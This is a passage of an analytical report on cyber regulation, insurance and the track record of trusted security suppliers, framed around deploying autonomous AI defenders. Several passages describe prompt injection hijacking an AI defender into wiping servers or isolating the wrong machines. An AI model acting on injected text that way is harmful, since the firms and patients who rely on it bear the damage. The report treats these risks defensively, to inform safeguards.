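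FedRAMP's rules are stricter than the directive in some ways. Suppliers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. In CISA's table, that assumption would cut the deadline from 14 days to three for an exposed flaw that gives total control but is not in the catalog. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) also recommends response times, the shortest being 12 hours. The 12-hour time applies to the class of certification with the tightest timetable, and only to flaws that attackers can reach from the internet, can probably exploit and could use to do the most serious harm. The time is counted from when the supplier has evaluated the flaw, and reducing the danger is enough to meet it. A company with a night shift could meet the 12-hour target by blocking the attack and leaving the full repair for later.

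### Whether any rule calls for autonomy

The required actions described by CISA, IANS Research and Inside Privacy do not include using an AI defender or changing a system without human approval. CISA's announcement mentions AI only as something attackers use. IANS Research lists automated reporting among agencies' tasks, but that means sending the status of each flaw to a government dashboard.

FedRAMP comes closer. The introduction to its rules describes finding and fixing flaws "through automated systems". The specific rule reads "Providers SHOULD use automated services", and FedRAMP uses "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements. A scheduled scan or a script that installs updates would count as an automated service without using a language model.

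Another FedRAMP rule requires suppliers to treat any failure of their process for finding and fixing flaws as a vulnerability. If a supplier used an AI agent for this work and the agent missed a flaw or broke a server, the supplier would have to record, assess and correct the failure. The rule was not written specifically for AI, but it is a rare case of an official document that both pushes suppliers to respond quickly and holds them responsible for the tools they use to do it.

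Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014* reports a different worry, that suppliers will rush to meet the automation and reporting requirements without becoming more secure. For example, a supplier could show an auditor that an agent closed thousands of tickets without showing that it closed the right ones.

The directive also sets no deadline for containing intruders who are already inside a network, where speed matters most because they might reach a second machine within half an hour. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”*, the directive concentrates on the edge of the network because intruders already inside mostly use stolen passwords and weak settings rather than software flaws. Against these intruders, CISA recommends stronger logins, safer settings and dividing networks into separate parts.

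### How insurers' demands grew

Insurers can go further than CISA with private companies, because a company needs their agreement to get cover. They have changed how much they ask of applicants more than once. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) describes early cyber insurers doing hands-on security assessments. Insurers replaced these with light questionnaires when data breach insurance became a soft market, where insurers compete for customers with low prices and easy terms.

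Ransomware losses led some cyber insurers to stop taking new customers and the rest to raise prices and tighten their requirements. *Cyber Insurance and End-of-Life Software* (2026), published by HeroDevs, a company that sells support for outdated software, cites figures from the ratings agency Fitch. Claims on standalone cyber policies amounted to about 73% of premiums in 2020, compared with an average of 42% over the previous five years. The average payout on a closed claim rose from $145,000 to $358,000 in a single year.

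The best-documented requirement is multifactor authentication (MFA), which makes users prove their identity with something besides a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy because the customer, International Control Services, had not deployed MFA as it had certified. The two sides agreed to an order voiding the policy from the beginning. The insurer for Hamilton, Ontario, refused to pay for a ransomware attack in February 2024 because the city hadn't finished installing MFA. Recovery cost $18.3 million, and councillors learned that the insurer had asked for MFA in late 2022.

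Insurers then became more interested in detection. Many now ask about EDR on their application forms, and some give better terms to customers with round-the-clock MDR. This brought insurance closer to the question of autonomy, because both EDR and MDR can involve disconnecting a machine before its owner approves. But customers can still satisfy insurers by having human analysts on call.

Insurance application forms have become longer. HeroDevs reports that applications before 2022 usually had 20 to 30 yes-or-no questions, while current ones have 40 to 60 and require supporting documents. Insurers also scan the applicant's public systems before issuing a policy, and some continue scanning afterwards. These scans can detect an unpatched server but not whether an AI agent inside the network has sensible permissions.

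None of the policies, endorsements and application questions described here requires an autonomous AI defender. An insurer could still ask for one in private negotiations or offer a discount for it. If insurers started asking about such agents on application forms, the Travelers case suggests that an insurer could have grounds to dispute a later claim from a firm that said its agent contained intrusions without approval, then switched approval back on after a false alarm.

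### Lower payouts for unpatched flaws

Some insurance policies limit payouts when attackers use a flaw that the customer should have patched. *A ticking time bomb* (2023), by the Australian law firm Allens, describes limits that apply when a patch was available and the customer had not acted within a set period, commonly 30 days. Some policies then pay nothing. Others reduce the maximum payout or increase the customer's share of the loss the longer the flaw stays unpatched, and cover may fall to as little as 5% to 10% of the original maximum.

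Chubb (2021), a large insurer, gives customers 45 days to install a patch. After that, it shifts more of the risk to the customer in steps at 46, 90, 180 and 365 days. Power Up Boston's *Neglected Software Vulnerabilities and Their Costs* (2023), from an IT company, illustrates Chubb's scale with a $1 million limit that falls to $500,000 after the first step. Actual figures vary by contract. Suppose the customer must also pay 5% of the loss from day 46. The insurer then pays:

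| Loss | Patch available for 45 days or less | Patch available for 46 to 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| $508,000 | $508,000 | $482,600 |
| $800,000 | $800,000 | $500,000 |

The smaller loss is the average cyber claim that Rosanes reports. Missing the deadline costs the customer $25,400 on a claim of that size, which is unlikely to change how the customer patches. On the larger loss, it costs $300,000. The clause therefore matters mostly to firms that worry about an unusually expensive attack.

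The length of the grace period matters more than the size of the penalty. In Verizon's data, the median time to a full patch was 43 days, so a typical patch would just meet Chubb's deadline but miss a 30-day one by 13 days. Neither deadline requires anything close to the speed of an autonomous agent. Chubb says it allows the grace period because some updates need testing before they are installed, which is a reason to patch more slowly.

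Insurers could also set shorter patching deadlines. Rosanes expects them to use CISA's three-day deadline as a benchmark, and IANS Research predicts that parts of the directive will appear in commercial policies. Firms would have to rush to install thousands of patches if insurers copied only the three-day figure, but if insurers also copied the four questions, only a few patches would be urgent and firms would have much more time for the rest.

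Canadian Underwriter's *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (2025) describes insurance clauses under which a customer loses its claim if it hasn't patched flaws with a severity score of 8 within 30 days. Tiago Henriques of the insurer Coalition objects that attackers only ever exploit 1% to 2% of published flaws. A severity score measures how bad an attack could be, not how likely it is, so such a clause can make firms hurry to fix flaws that no attacker will use.

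It is hard to tell how common these clauses are. Allens wrote that many market-standard policies contained such limits. Coalition's *Taking Responsibility in the Age of Non-Stop CVEs* says they aren't widely deployed, though Coalition has seen several new ones, especially outside the United States. Coalition has a reason to describe them as unusual, because it competes by not using them, but the two accounts may differ only because they reflect different countries. Many firms can still buy cover without a patching deadline.

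### Who pays when the defender causes the loss

A firm that adopts an AI defender to meet its insurer's deadline takes on a new risk, and its policies may not cover that risk. Most firms would look to one of three kinds of insurance. A cyber policy pays for the firm's own losses from attacks and for some claims by others. A general liability policy covers injury and physical damage to other people. A technology errors policy covers customers' claims that the firm's technology or services failed. Contracts differ, but the usual results are roughly these:

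| What happens | Cyber policy | General liability policy | Technology errors policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers hijack the agent and wipe the firm's servers | Probably pays, as for other attacks | Does not pay for the firm's own loss | Does not pay for the firm's own loss |
| The agent locks out the firm's staff by mistake | Pays only if it covers system failures as well as attacks | Does not pay | Does not pay |
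| The agent shuts down an online service and customers sue | May not pay, because there was no attack | Rarely pays, because lost income isn't physical damage | Probably pays, if the service is one the policy covers |
| The agent disconnects a medical device and a patient is hurt | Usually excludes bodily injury | May pay | Usually excludes bodily injury |

If an attacker hijacks an agent, the firm and its insurer could also dispute whether the policy covers the damage. Cyber policies often define an attack in terms of unauthorized access. In a prompt injection, the attacker may never log in, and the agent does the damage with permissions the firm granted. The insurer could argue that nobody gained unauthorized access, while the firm would answer that it never authorized the attacker's instructions. The outcome would depend on the policy's exact wording.

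New exclusions for AI could remove some of this cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that many American insurers use. Its endorsement CG 40 47, dated January 2026, lets a general liability insurer exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. A companion form, CG 40 48, applies the exclusion only to cover for harms such as defamation and copyright infringement in advertising. Every insurer in the country can now use CG 40 47, according to State of AI's anonymous guide *The AI Insurance Application Playbook*, but some may not have added it.

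In the table, the ISO exclusion matters most for the patient because it would remove the one policy likely to pay for the injury. The form defines generative AI by its ability to create content such as text or code, which describes a defender that runs on a language model. The definition might not include a system such as Microsoft's attack disruption, which chooses from a fixed set of responses. Insurance could therefore cover a mistake by one defender but not the same mistake by the other.

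ISO's forms don't change cyber or technology errors and omissions policies, but some insurers have written their own exclusions for those. W. R. Berkley, for example, has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including errors and omissions, that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A security supplier whose policy includes such an exclusion could lose its cover for the product it sells.

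Other insurers are adding coverage for AI. State of AI lists a policy endorsement from Coalition for security events involving AI, one from Embroker for errors in AI-assisted services, and separate AI liability insurance of up to $25 million from Armilla and Lloyd's. Coalition's endorsement includes fraud that uses faked voices or video, which is an outside attack on the customer. A firm would need to ask whether the endorsement also covers mistakes by its own AI defender.

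Insurers may set separate limits for a failure that hits many customers at once. Chubb sells special terms for "widespread events", because one attack on software that thousands of firms use could cost more than the insurance industry can pay. The category includes attacks through trusted, certified software. Chubb's examples include NotPetya and a 2021 attack that it attributes to managed security providers. The hijacking of a shared AI defender would probably count. A firm could then have its lowest cover for a failure that hits many customers at once, which is the greatest danger of relying on a shared supplier.

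### Rewarding speed without insuring mistakes

An insurance policy can reward fast patching while leaving the agent's mistakes uninsured. The firm from the earlier example has a 50% chance each year of a serious attack and loses $10 million in a break-in. Suppose its insurer normally covers 80% of the loss from a break-in, but only 20% if the firm has missed the policy's patching deadline. Under the firm's slow approval process, every break-in happens after the deadline, but with any of the three alternatives, the few remaining break-ins happen before it.

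The table gives each alternative's yearly benefit to the firm, compared with keeping the slow process, if premiums stay the same. All the numbers are again invented.

| Option | No patching deadline, agent's mistakes uninsured | Patching deadline, agent's mistakes uninsured | Patching deadline, insurer pays 80% of agent's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent, broad access | −$0.30m | +$0.60m | +$1.00m |
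| Autonomous agent, narrow access | −$0.14m | +$0.76m | +$0.97m |
| On-call staff | −$0.15m | +$0.75m | +$0.75m |

Without a deadline, the firm changes nothing. Its insurance already covers most of the cost of a break-in, so it gains little by preventing one, and it would have to pay for an AI agent's mistakes itself. With a deadline, giving an agent broad access, giving it narrow access, and keeping staff on call all become better for the firm than changing nothing. The firm prefers narrow access or on-call staff because it would pay the full cost of a powerful agent's mistakes. If the insurer covers those mistakes too, the firm chooses broad access, which is the worst of the three options for everyone combined.

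An AI exclusion can therefore help by giving firms a reason to limit what their agents can reach, but only if firms know about it. A firm that wrongly believed its policy covered the agent would choose broad access, expecting to gain $1 million a year, but would gain only $0.6 million. The policy also doesn't address the $0.7 million of expected damage to others unless it makes the firm pay for that too.

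An insurer could get a similar result by covering agents only if they have narrow permissions. CNA set a comparable condition for ordinary security measures in a policy it sold to Cottage Health System, which became the subject of a 2015 dispute. The policy required the customer to maintain the measures listed in its application and excluded losses if it failed to. For an AI defender, the list could include an emergency stop and a limit on how many machines the agent may isolate in an hour.

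### Whether insurance improves security

These incentives matter only if insurers can get customers to change their behavior. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), Woods and Moore examined how insurers might do this, including by assessing applicants, requiring particular security measures, and helping after an attack. They found that market pressures limited how well these methods worked. An insurer that demands more than its rivals risks losing customers, and some of the benefit of making its customers safer goes to others.

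Critics had argued that cyber insurance encourages ransomware by paying the criminals. In *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023), the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay a ransom than uninsured ones. That answers the objection, but it doesn't show that insured firms are harder to break into.

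Insurers' data suggest that warnings alone have limited effect. HeroDevs cites a report by Coalition on 614 businesses that declined to fix critical problems the insurer had found before issuing their policies. All of them suffered ransomware attacks in 2024, losing a total of $307 million, or an average of about $500,000 each. These figures show only that some customers ignored warnings. Judging whether the scans helped overall would also require the number of businesses that were warned and fixed the problem.

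Coalition also found that customers with at least one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. The flaw itself may explain only part of that difference, because firms that leave flaws open may also have weak passwords and poor backups. In that case, an agent that patched the flaw would remove only some of the extra risk.

The cyber insurance market has softened again. Average prices fell by 3.3% in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures from the Council of Insurance Agents and Brokers cited by HeroDevs. This time, insurers have kept the longer application forms and evidence requirements introduced after 2021. HeroDevs argues that they have also tightened policy wording for customers with outdated software. HeroDevs profits if firms fear such clauses, but cutting prices while tightening wording would make commercial sense, because customers can compare prices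 more easily than exclusions.

Insurers are unlikely to insist on autonomous defenders soon, because in a soft market a customer that objected could find another insurer. Insurers also have little claims history to show that such agents reduce their losses. ThreatBeat's *Insurers May Limit Payments in Cases of Unpatched CVEs* suggests that payment limits for unpatched flaws could spread if growing demand gives insurers more bargaining power. That would also make it easier for insurers to shorten patching deadlines. Firms that couldn't meet the deadlines with their existing staff would have to choose between hiring more people, using an autonomous agent and accepting less insurance.

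## The record of managed security and remote updating

Organizations gave MDR firms and other suppliers power over their computers long before AI agents could use it. A managed service provider, which runs other companies' IT, can log in to their machines as an administrator. Security software updates itself on millions of computers at once. Insurance claims give some idea of how much customers have benefited from these arrangements, and four large failures between about 2014 and 2024 show the damage that can result.

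### Claims at firms with and without monitoring

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, combines its clients' answers to a long security questionnaire with their claims records for the year to November 2021. Firms without advanced endpoint security, a forerunner of today's EDR, were 2.23 times as likely to have a cyber event as firms with it. For a security operations center, whether in-house or outsourced, the ratio was 2.19. These ratios don't show how common events were, since 2.23 could describe rates of about 22% without the measure and 10% with it, or 2.2% and 1%.

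Centers that work around the clock and can contain attacks themselves have a ratio of only 1.56, although one would expect them to protect firms better than basic centers do. The difference could easily be chance, since 88% of firms had a basic center and 85% had a fuller one, so the comparison depends on a small group of firms.

Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) describes a later study of how widely firms had installed EDR. The study covered thousands of organizations, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Each 25% increase in the coverage of workstations and laptops was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. If the drops compound, a breach is 34% less likely with full coverage than with none, compared with the 55% that a ratio of 2.23 implies.

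According to At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), the Akira group accounted for more than 40% of the ransomware claims that At-Bay, an insurer that also sells MDR, received in 2025. Many of Akira's attacks went from break-in to ransomware within hours or minutes, and two thirds came at night or on weekends. Of its victims, 60% had a leading EDR product. The only ones that avoided full encryption also had MDR around the clock.

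The 60% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of At-Bay's customers had EDR. If 60% of them did, firms with EDR were as likely to become victims as firms without it. If 82% did, as in Marsh McLennan's sample, they were only about a third as likely. At-Bay also doesn't report how many firms with MDR had data encrypted anyway.

None of At-Bay's own MDR customers filed an Akira claim in 2025. The more customers the service had, the stronger this is as evidence that it works. If one insured firm in 500 files such a claim each year, a group of 500 customers has a 37% chance of filing none even if the service does nothing. For 1,500 customers, the chance is 5%.

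In one attack that At-Bay describes, an intruder with stolen login details began probing 126 machines at 2:10 a.m. At-Bay's team noticed within 10 minutes and contained the attack within 15, before the intruder got into any of them. The company picked a case that flatters its service, but it shows that a night shift with authority to act can contain an attack in less than 29 minutes, the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports. At-Bay advertises the service as "AI-powered", yet it attributes the good results of MDR to "actual human experts watching the network".

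### The Sophos survey

The largest reported benefit comes from Sophos, another company that sells MDR. In late 2024, it commissioned a survey covering 282 cyberattack claims at 232 organizations with 50 to 3,000 employees. Adam's *ROI の定量化*, the Japanese version of Sophos's article on the results, compares three groups. One group had no MDR provider but used EDR or XDR (a broader version of EDR that also draws on sources such as email and cloud services).

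| | Basic endpoint protection | EDR or XDR | MDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 63 | 109 | 60 |
| Claims | 83 | 129 | 70 |
| Median amount claimed | $3 million | $500,000 | $75,000 |
| Full recovery within a week | 18% | 27% | 47% |
| Predicted recovery time after ransomware | 40 days | 55 days | 3 days |

The median claim was 97.5% smaller with MDR than with basic protection. Sophos checked its findings with statistical models that adjust for factors including industry, size, type of insurance and general level of security. After ransomware, firms with EDR or XDR recovered more slowly than those with only basic protection. Adam suggests that some firms try to solve the problem themselves and call in experts too late, which would mean that a tool can do harm when nobody can use it well.

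All these firms had made a claim, so the survey can't show whether MDR prevents claims. It may not even show that MDR reduces losses. Suppose a firm without monitoring suffers ten intrusions, notices only the three worst and claims $3 million for each. A firm with MDR suffers the same ten, notices them all and also claims $75,000 for each of the other seven. Its median claim is $75,000, as in the survey, although MDR has prevented nothing. The survey could also understate the benefit of MDR, because a service that stops most small attacks leaves mostly serious ones to claim for.

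Vanson Bourne, the survey firm, lists 400 interviews on its page *The impact of cybersecurity products and services on cyber insurance claims* (2025). If the other 168 were with firms that had made no claim, comparing claim rates across all 400 would have been more informative. The dollar amounts also look high. At-Bay puts its average ransomware claim at $508,000 overall and $688,000 for its largest customers. Sophos asked how much firms had claimed, which can be more than insurers paid.

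Sophos also left out claims for outages that security suppliers caused. The survey covered the 12 months before late 2024, so it measured the benefits of these products but excluded their most expensive failure, the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

In *Coalition is Now Offering Premium Credits to MDR Customers*, Roberts (2024) writes that firms with MDR respond to incidents 50% faster on average, and announces that the insurer will take up to 12.5% off premiums for customers with approved services, including Coalition's own. An insurer that expected claims to fall by anything close to 97.5% could afford a much bigger discount. But premiums also pay for things other than claims, and an insurer doesn't have to pass on all its savings, so the discount is at most weak evidence of the size of the effect.

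### Who buys protection

Firms that buy MDR probably differ from other firms in ways that also affect their losses. Marsh McLennan's ratios suggest this. Aiming to patch high-severity flaws within a week has a ratio of 2.19, but aiming to patch critical flaws, which are worse, has a ratio of only 1.57. If speed alone explained the results, the ratio for critical flaws should be higher. More likely, the 24% of firms that aim to patch even high-severity flaws within a week are well run in many other ways.

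Selection can also make a useful measure look harmful. Requiring MFA for all administrator accounts has a ratio of 0.85, meaning firms with this rule had more events than firms without it. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues found that among 993 Israeli firms, those with more precautions also reported more incidents. Many firms buy protection after an attack, and attackers prefer the large firms that can most easily afford it.

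To separate cause from effect, Gandal and colleagues used a 2017 government security directive issued well before the incidents in their data. Firms that had fully implemented it had an average of 15.8 out of 20 precautions, compared with 14.7 at the others. In the past year, 42% of the firms that had fully implemented it had dealt with an incident, compared with 49% of the others. If the extra precautions explain the whole difference, each one reduces the chance of an incident by about six percentage points. The full analysis also adjusts for size, industry and use of cloud services. For the firms at greatest risk, it predicts that adopting six basic precautions cuts the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

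The method assumes that implementing the directive affects incidents only through the number of precautions. A firm that works through more than 140 pages of government guidance may also have more careful staff, which would make the estimate too high. One of the six precautions is software that detects and responds to malware on computers, but the analysis doesn't isolate its effect. It also counts failed attacks as incidents.

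Purchase data confirm that firms buy protection after an attack. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) pairs 102 US organizations hit by ransomware in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones that were not. In 2018, both groups had products for an average of about 1.5 of five basic security functions, such as protection and detection. By 2022, the average was 2.42 for the victims and 1.93 for the others. The 2022 figures alone could give the false impression that having more security products makes an attack more likely.

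Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed 18 studies of security measures and found that few could establish cause and effect. The evidence on monitoring came entirely from questionnaires. They concluded that monitoring helps, but less than patching and hardening (removing unnecessary features and insecure settings). Both are affiliated with Coalition, which sells monitoring, so their ranking is more believable because it favors work that customers' own staff can do.

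EDR monitored by a person therefore probably reduces losses, but nobody has measured precisely by how much. None of the studies separates customers who authorize their provider to isolate machines immediately from customers who require a phone call first, the comparison that matters most for autonomous defenders.

### Four failures of trusted suppliers

In the Cloud Hopper campaign, hackers working with China's Ministry of State Security broke into managed service providers to reach the providers' customers. They sent the providers' employees emails carrying malware, stole administrator passwords, and entered customers' networks through the same remote connections the providers' engineers used, so customers could mistake their logins for routine maintenance. The US Justice Department charged two Chinese men over the campaign in December 2018. Reuters later named eight large providers among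 the victims, including IBM, Fujitsu and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and reported that some providers had withheld information from customers.

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors networks and often stores administrator passwords for the equipment on them. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the system that turns Orion's source code into a finished program. They added a backdoor, or hidden way in, during that process, so SolarWinds signed the result as genuine and, starting in March 2020, sent it to customers as a normal update. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a breach of its own network.

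Kaseya's VSA software lets a managed service provider run commands on all its customers' computers from one server. On July 2, 2021, the start of a holiday weekend in the United States, the ransomware gang REvil used flaws not yet publicly known to take over VSA servers that providers ran themselves. It then sent the providers' customers ransomware disguised as a Kaseya fix. Kaseya had advised users to exempt its working folders from antivirus scans, and the ransomware arrived in one of those folders. In April, Dutch researchers had privately warned Kaseya of one of the flaws, but the company had not finished the patch by the time of the attack.

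CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, an EDR product, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out a file of new instructions for detecting attacks. The instructions referred to 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20, so it tried to read invalid memory and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had missed the error because of a separate bug. Affected computers crashed again each time they restarted, so people had to delete the file by hand on many of them.

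| | Number affected | Time to detect and recover | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hopper | At least eight large providers, with customers in at least 12 countries | Years; some intruders returned after providers had removed them | Mainly customers, who lost trade secrets and other data |
| SolarWinds | Up to 18,000 customers installed the backdoor; hackers went further at nine US agencies and about 100 companies | Almost nine months to discover, then months of rebuilding | Customers paid for their own investigations and repairs; SolarWinds also spent tens of millions of dollars |
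| Kaseya | Fewer than 60 direct customers, and up to 1,500 businesses that those customers served | Hours to detect, nine days until a patch, almost three weeks until Kaseya had a decryption key for all victims | Mainly the victims and their insurers |
| CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate | 78 minutes to withdraw the file; about ten days until 99% of sensors were online | Mainly customers |

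The affected businesses had often not chosen the supplier themselves. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its roughly 800 stores after the Kaseya attack because the company that managed its cash registers used VSA. The attack compromised fewer than 60 of Kaseya's direct customers and, through them, up to 1,500 businesses, an average of about 25 per provider.

The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies, not counting Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, leaving more than $4 billion uninsured.

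### Hijacked suppliers and honest mistakes

CrowdStrike made a mistake, while in the other three cases attackers took over access that customers had given to a supplier. These failures call for different safeguards. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the file to a few machines first. If it had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the company could have stopped the rollout. Some customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind on sensor software to guard against faulty updates. But that setting didn't apply to detection instructions, so their machines received the file at the same time as everyone else's.

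A trial of the SolarWinds update would probably have found nothing wrong, because the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks and then did no visible damage. A customer that delayed every update by a month would still have installed it well before anyone discovered the backdoor. The Kaseya attack involved no real update to delay, because the gang used the product's ordinary ability to run programs on other machines.

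Narrower access helps against both kinds of failure. The SolarWinds backdoor had to contact the hackers' servers over the internet, and CISA later agreed that a firewall blocking such connections would have neutralized it. CrowdStrike could similarly run more of its sensor outside the kernel, so that an error there would stop the sensor but leave the computer working. However, a program with less access may detect less of what an attacker does.

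Attackers also choose their victims, while a faulty update hits every machine that can't process it. The SolarWinds hackers pursued about 110 of the up to 18,000 organizations with the compromised product. Counting all of a compromised product's customers therefore overestimates how many an attacker will harm, but those who are harmed may lose much more than a few days' work. Because attackers are selective, most customers see no sign of a hijacking, whereas CrowdStrike's mistake was obvious within minutes.

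A quick response helped in one emergency but was not enough in the other. Within hours, Kaseya shut down the servers it ran for customers and told those who ran their own to switch them off, which probably spared many customers. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, but an average of more than 100,000 machines crashed each minute during that time, and many of them couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction.

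### What customers did afterward

Most CrowdStrike and SolarWinds customers stayed. CrowdStrike reported that it retained about 97% of its recurring revenue from existing customers in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, after offering them extra products as compensation. Nearly nine in ten SolarWinds customers renewed their maintenance contracts in 2021. Germany's cybersecurity office and the trade association Bitkom surveyed German companies affected by the CrowdStrike outage and found that about one in ten had since changed security products or planned to.

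Customers may have stayed for reasons other than loyalty. Many contracts run for several years, and replacing a security product on every machine is slow and risky. Hajizada and colleagues list integration, compatibility and training among the costs of switching. Customers may also have judged that the mistake was unlikely to happen again, or that a competitor could make it too.

The ransomware victims in that study moved toward large suppliers and toward those that sell several kinds of security product. The increase is large in percentage terms, partly because the victims started with fewer such products. They added about one more product from the largest suppliers than the comparison group did, and about a third of a product more from suppliers with a broad range. These firms had suffered ordinary ransomware attacks, and customers whose supplier had failed them might react differently.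 Still, even a small shift adds to the risk of correlated failure.

Most limits on vendors' access came from government agencies and software companies rather than from customers. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected versions of Orion on the day SolarWinds disclosed the backdoor. After its outage, CrowdStrike began releasing detection instructions in stages and let customers choose when to receive them, although customers that delay the instructions also delay protection against the newest attacks. Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually, and has been building a way for their products to run outside the kernel.

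### Courts and contracts

Contracts left customers with most of the losses. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike outage and put its losses at around $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers responded that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. That cap would cover less than 2% of Delta's losses, compared with 4% in the earlier example of a liability cap.

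Delta sued in Georgia, and in May 2025 a judge allowed much of the case to continue, including a claim of gross negligence. Liability caps often don't protect a grossly negligent supplier, so the ruling gave Delta a chance to recover more than the contract allows. The judge decided only whether Delta's allegations, if true, could support a case.

People outside the contract have had less success. In 2025, a federal judge in Texas dismissed airline passengers' lawsuit against CrowdStrike because federal law on airline services overrode their claims. The passengers' delays are a clear example of a security externality.

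SolarWinds' shareholders did better than its customers. The company agreed in 2022 to settle their lawsuit for $26 million, which it expected its insurers to pay. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023 over their public statements about security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. These cases concerned what the company told investors, so they would have done little to compensate a government agency that had to rebuild its network.

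In 2024, a US court sentenced Yaroslav Vasinskyi, one of the hackers in the Kaseya attack, to more than 13 years in prison and ordered him to pay over $16 million in restitution, which victims can collect only if he has the money.

Liability and the fear of losing customers, which economic models often rely on to make a supplier careful, were not very strong in these cases. CrowdStrike's share price fell by about a third in the two weeks after the outage but had recovered by early 2025. A supplier of AI defenders could reasonably expect to survive a serious failure and leave most of the cost with its customers.

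### How far the precedent carries over

An AI defender that deploys patches or isolates machines would have much the same access as VSA or Falcon, and a mistake or hijacking at a shared supplier could spread just as quickly. Limits on what a supplier can reach and a way to restore unresponsive machines would therefore matter here too.

Staged releases would be less useful for an AI agent than for an update like CrowdStrike's. CrowdStrike's file did the same thing on every machine with the same version of the sensor, so a crash on the first thousand would have predicted a crash on the next million. An AI agent's actions depend on what it reads, so it could behave well in a trial for weeks and then isolate the wrong servers when an unusual log entry appears. Releasing the agent to 1% of customers first would test its ordinary behavior, but not its response to text that an attacker has yet to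 write.

Attackers might also need less access to take control of an AI defender. The SolarWinds hackers had to get inside the company's build system, and REvil needed unknown flaws in VSA. Prompt injection may be enough against an AI defender, which, unlike the older software, can treat ordinary text as an instruction.

Like AI defenders, employees of managed service providers chose their own actions and could be deceived, and the Cloud Hopper campaign began with emails that fooled them. But employees differ in what they fall for, so deceiving one analyst doesn't deceive every analyst at the company, whereas copies of one model are likely to fall for the same message.

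An AI agent's mistakes would also be harder to explain afterward. CrowdStrike traced its outage to a mismatch in the number of inputs (20 versus 21) and could fix it. If an AI agent disconnects a hospital's servers, there may be no faulty line of code to find, and the agent may not repeat the decision when engineers run the same case again. A customer trying to prove gross negligence would have to show what testing a careful supplier would have done, but there is little established practice to use as a comparison.

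The benefits of MDR don't necessarily carry over to automated services either. Coalition describes automated detection and response as the "high-velocity successor" to MDR, and blames MDR's reliance on a human in the loop for delays and inconsistent results. In November 2025 it bought Wirespeed, whose platform sorts alerts in milliseconds, according to Insurance Journal's *Coalition Acquires MDR Provider Wirespeed* (2025). Yet the favorable claims data come from services in which people investigated alerts and led the response. At-Bay credits those people with stopping Akira, and in Sophos's survey, firms that had the tools without the outside team recovered more slowly. These results therefore aren't evidence that a service without analysts works, though it may well be faster.

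## Tests of AI patching and incident response

Controlled tests can measure what an AI agent does without human help, whereas claims data on MDR reflects the combined work of the software and the analysts who use it. Shahriar and colleagues find that research on security agents concentrates on tasks with immediate, verifiable feedback. Patching suits such tests because a computer can rerun an attack on the repaired program, but a decision to disconnect a machine is harder to score.

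### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to develop systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours on open-source programs in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, or 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. These totals combine the results of all seven systems, and a customer would normally have only one. The systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes.

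DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, but tasks included proving that a flaw exists and judging bug reports, as well as writing patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, or over $8,000 for each planted flaw that was patched. That figure includes the cost of finding flaws and of much duplicated work.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and the teams supplied patches for 11. In a follow-up program that ended in March 2026, the teams found 83 vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

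In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) attributed most of the gap in the final's scores to reliability. The systems that finished second and third largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one program, the network analyzer Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system ran out of memory and never recovered. A system that used ordinary techniques but kept running could have placed in the top three. A defender that stalls overnight leaves its customer unprotected, so the customer would need an independent alarm to report that it has stopped.

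The competition's scoring was also more lenient about mistakes than a business could be. A team lost only about 6% of its score for a program if half of its submissions for that program were wrong. Shellphish, a finalist, filtered its patches strictly and submitted no wrong ones, but it earned less than a third as many patching points as the winner. Strict filtering explains only part of that difference, because technical faults also held the team back. Still, an agent that acts alone could reasonably make a similar trade-off by deploying only the patches it has tested most thoroughly and passing the rest to a person.

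### How researchers judge a patch

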